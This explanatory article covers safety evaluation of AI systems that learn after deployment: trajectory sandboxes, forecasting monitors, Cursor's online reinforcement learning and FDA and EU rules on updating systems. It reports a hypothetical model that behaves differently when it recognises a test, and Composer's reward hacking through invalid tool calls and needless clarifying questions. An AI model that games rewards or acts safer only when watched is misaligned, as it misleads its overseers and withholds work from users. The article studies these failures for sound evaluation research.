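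The share of the estimate that has been replaced is only a rough guide to whether a test result still holds. If demand stays at 200 loaves, the forecaster can replace its whole estimate and still predict 200. But a small change can reverse a result that was close to the limit. If a program refuses any request with a risk score above 0.5, a request that scored 0.52 in the test will get through once its score falls by 0.03, while one that scored 0.9 would still be refused after the same change. Testers should record whether the system passed and how far each result was from the limit.

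A test of outputs also doesn't measure how fast a system learns. Two forecasters that both predict 200 loaves pass the same test, even if one has a step size of 0.1 and the other 0.5. A single false record would move the second five times as far as the first. To find this difference in advance, the tester has to let both learn.

### Why tests of a fixed model expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts with how developers usually release language models. They train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. The test stays valid until the next release because users get the same model that the testers examined.

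The post then imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests but keeps updating its weights from users' reactions. Over six months, three things could go wrong:

- Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them than the test showed.
- Users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have a good reason. Updates that reward satisfied users teach it to refuse less often, without anyone attacking it.
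- It learns to recognise the style of a formal test and behaves more cautiously there, so even a new test gives the wrong answer.

These scenarios are invented, but *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a 2026 review of robots that keep improving after release, cites a related study that found safety can degrade as agents update themselves.

If the system also learns from the tests, constant retesting may teach it to pass them without making it safer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a new test whenever a model moves too far from its tested state, but there is no mature way to measure that distance. The distance between old and new weights would be a poor measure, because weights in a normalised network can grow without changing its output.

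Another proposal is to find the internal features that make a model refuse harmful requests and check that those features still work after each batch of updates. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. However, current methods for finding such features assume that the model does not change.

### Evaluating trajectories

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, makes the broader proposal that evaluators should study a system's trajectory, meaning the path its behaviour can take as it learns. Fazl Barez wrote the Oxford post and co-wrote this paper, so the two are not independent.

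They distinguish three places where a system can store what it learns:

| Where learning is stored | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The context of a conversation | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
| An external memory | Across sessions | Delete or restore entries |
| The weights | Across sessions | Restore earlier weights |

If the system learns only in context, a test of a freshly started model applies again at the start of each new session. With the other two kinds of learning, changes can accumulate across sessions.

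Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to build sandboxes, trial environments where many copies of a system learn over long series of interactions. Evaluators can write the interactions themselves, simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals, they pause learning, test what the system can do and what it tends to do, then resume learning. Pausing keeps the system from learning from the test, although it may still recognise that it is being tested.

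*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) suggests that tests vary the order in which users disclose things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. Memory settings can change what a model with fixed weights does from one session to the next. The paper adds that simulated users can't establish whether real people would become distressed or dependent. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* recommends that tests of humanoid robots include changes to the robot's own body.

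The sandbox records can then serve as training data for a monitor that forecasts behaviour after release. Each example combines the system's state, the interactions that followed and the behaviour that evaluators measured later. The monitor should report the uncertainty of its forecasts and warn when a path becomes hard to predict. For a learner that adjusts its own learning speed, the state has to include the step sizes and traces as well as the weights. Without them, the monitor couldn't distinguish the two forecasters that both predict 200 loaves.

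### When forecasts fail

One of the two obstacles Pacchiardi and colleagues name is that tiny differences in a system's state or inputs may grow into large differences in behaviour, as in weather forecasting. If a difference doubles with each update, it grows about a thousandfold in 10 updates. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only 10 updates.

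With the bakery's forecaster at a fixed step size of 0.1, differences shrink instead. Two copies that start at 200 and 210 and receive the same sales are about 1 loaf apart after 22 updates. Adjusting the step size can weaken this tendency. In the earlier change-point example, sales of 230 moved the forecast from 200 to about 209, while sales of 240 moved it to about 235, so a difference of 10 loaves in sales became a difference of 26 in the forecast.

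The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states, or attractors, and the sandbox may reach only some of them. The bakery that bakes exactly what it forecasts can get stuck with a forecast that is too low, because its recorded sales can't exceed what it baked. A sandbox in which the bakery always bakes plenty would never show this.

Evaluators can demonstrate either problem with a few runs, but good results from many runs don't rule it out. If 1 in 1,000 copies ends up behaving dangerously, 300 independent sandbox runs have a 74% chance of missing the problem. Among 10,000 deployed copies, about 10 would be dangerous. An attacker can make this worse by searching for the rare inputs that cause the dangerous behavior.

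Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest designing systems that are easier to forecast. Developers could use update rules that shrink differences, stop the system's learning when forecasts become unreliable, or pause the system and roll it back when a monitor raises an alarm. They also consider changing what drives a system to explore. Curiosity can lead a system to states the sandbox would otherwise miss, but makes it more sensitive to small differences. Avoiding surprise makes a system more stable, but may trap it in a bad end state.

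### Objections to trajectory evaluation

One objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true but say only experiments on current systems can settle the question. Their paper contains no such experiments, so it is still unclear how useful the forecasts would be.

Existing safeguards seem insufficient for slow changes in behaviour, where each answer can look acceptable on its own. Output filters can block clearly harmful answers, but they may miss new abilities or catch them too late. Evaluators already fine-tune and attack models before release to find out what they could become, but current tests make little use of information about how people will use the system.

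A third objection is that users can already build agents with designs that nobody tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree this is a problem but see it as another reason to study how agents change.

Researchers in traditional online learning can test a system after every update. This is still possible for a general-purpose system when all users share one model, and at least one company does it. It becomes impossible when the system learns separately for each user.

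### Which deployed systems already learn from use

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two models whose weights it updates from live use. One is Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that releasing a new version and collecting data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so each version would have served roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

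The training method requires these frequent releases. It rewards accepted suggestions and penalises rejected ones, but its gradient formula works only with suggestions from the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect data it can train on.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release an improved version of Composer, a larger model that carries out programming tasks, as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each candidate and releases it only if there are no significant regressions.

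| System | What changes through use | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | Weights | About every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer, March 2026 | Weights | As often as every 5 hours |
| ChatGPT and Claude, January 2026 | Conversation context and stored memory | In separate updates by the developer |

The last row follows the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which notes that developers disclose little about how often they update these models. In 2025, Jain wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months.

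Composer is hard to classify as continual learning or not. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions released by a provider from their definition of continual learning, but Composer's weights can change several times a day in response to use. Neither Cursor post describes a learning rate that adjusts itself.

If Cursor compares each version only with the previous one, small losses can add up. One release every five hours makes 144 releases in 30 days, so a test that allows a loss of 0.1 percentage points per release would allow a total loss of 14.4 points.

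Learning from use can go wrong, as it did with Cursor's model Composer, which calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The problem was visible only as a trend across versions, because asking a question can be reasonable in any single case.

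### US and EU rules on learning after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. A manufacturer can avoid this for changes specified in an approved predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers these plans for devices that use AI, including those that update automatically.

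A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA's current guidance, from August 2025, keeps this structure. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan would generally be breaking the law.

The 2024 text gives the example of a hospital monitor that warns when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the monitor to give fewer false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If retraining also lets the monitor predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise that ability.

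Several of the FDA's recommendations concern learning speed. Manufacturers should state how often they expect updates, from once a year or less to continuously, and whether all devices will change in the same way. They should identify what triggers retraining and justify changes to training settings. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting the possible changes. Manufacturers should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because comparing it only with the previous version can miss a gradual loss of performance.

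Two articles of the EU AI Act cover systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and Article 43 requires a new one after a substantial modification. Changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

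The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

### Could a plan include a range of speeds?

A permitted range of step sizes seems to fit both sets of rules, since a manufacturer can specify the range in advance and use a log to check that the system stayed within it. The FDA leaves the choice of boundaries to the manufacturer and recommends discussing automatic updates with the agency first. It is unclear whether reviewers would accept a range of step sizes as a specific enough change.

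Suppose a plan for the bakery allows step sizes from 0.05 to 0.3, with one update a day, and requires a new test once half of the tested behaviour is gone. The test is due after 2 days if the step size stays at 0.3, and after 14 days if it stays at 0.05. A fixed schedule would need a test every 2 days to cover the fastest case, while a schedule based on the logged step sizes could often allow more time between tests.

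In more complex systems, the same step size can correct a little of an error or overshoot it, so the plan should limit the measured share of an error that one update corrects instead of the step size. The manufacturer could introduce an error of known size into a copy of the system, as in the monitoring check described earlier, and require one update to correct between 5% and 30% of it.

A speed limit, like the caps described earlier, only slows learning from false data, so the plan also needs a limit on the total change since the last test, along with the performance checks that the FDA already recommends.

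Sandbox runs could help the manufacturer choose the range of learning speeds. Copies of the device could learn at different speeds from the same real shifts and false data. The slowest copies that still recover in time would set the lower limit, and the fastest ones that stay within the safety criteria would set the upper limit. If no speed meets both requirements, the device shouldn't update automatically under those conditions.
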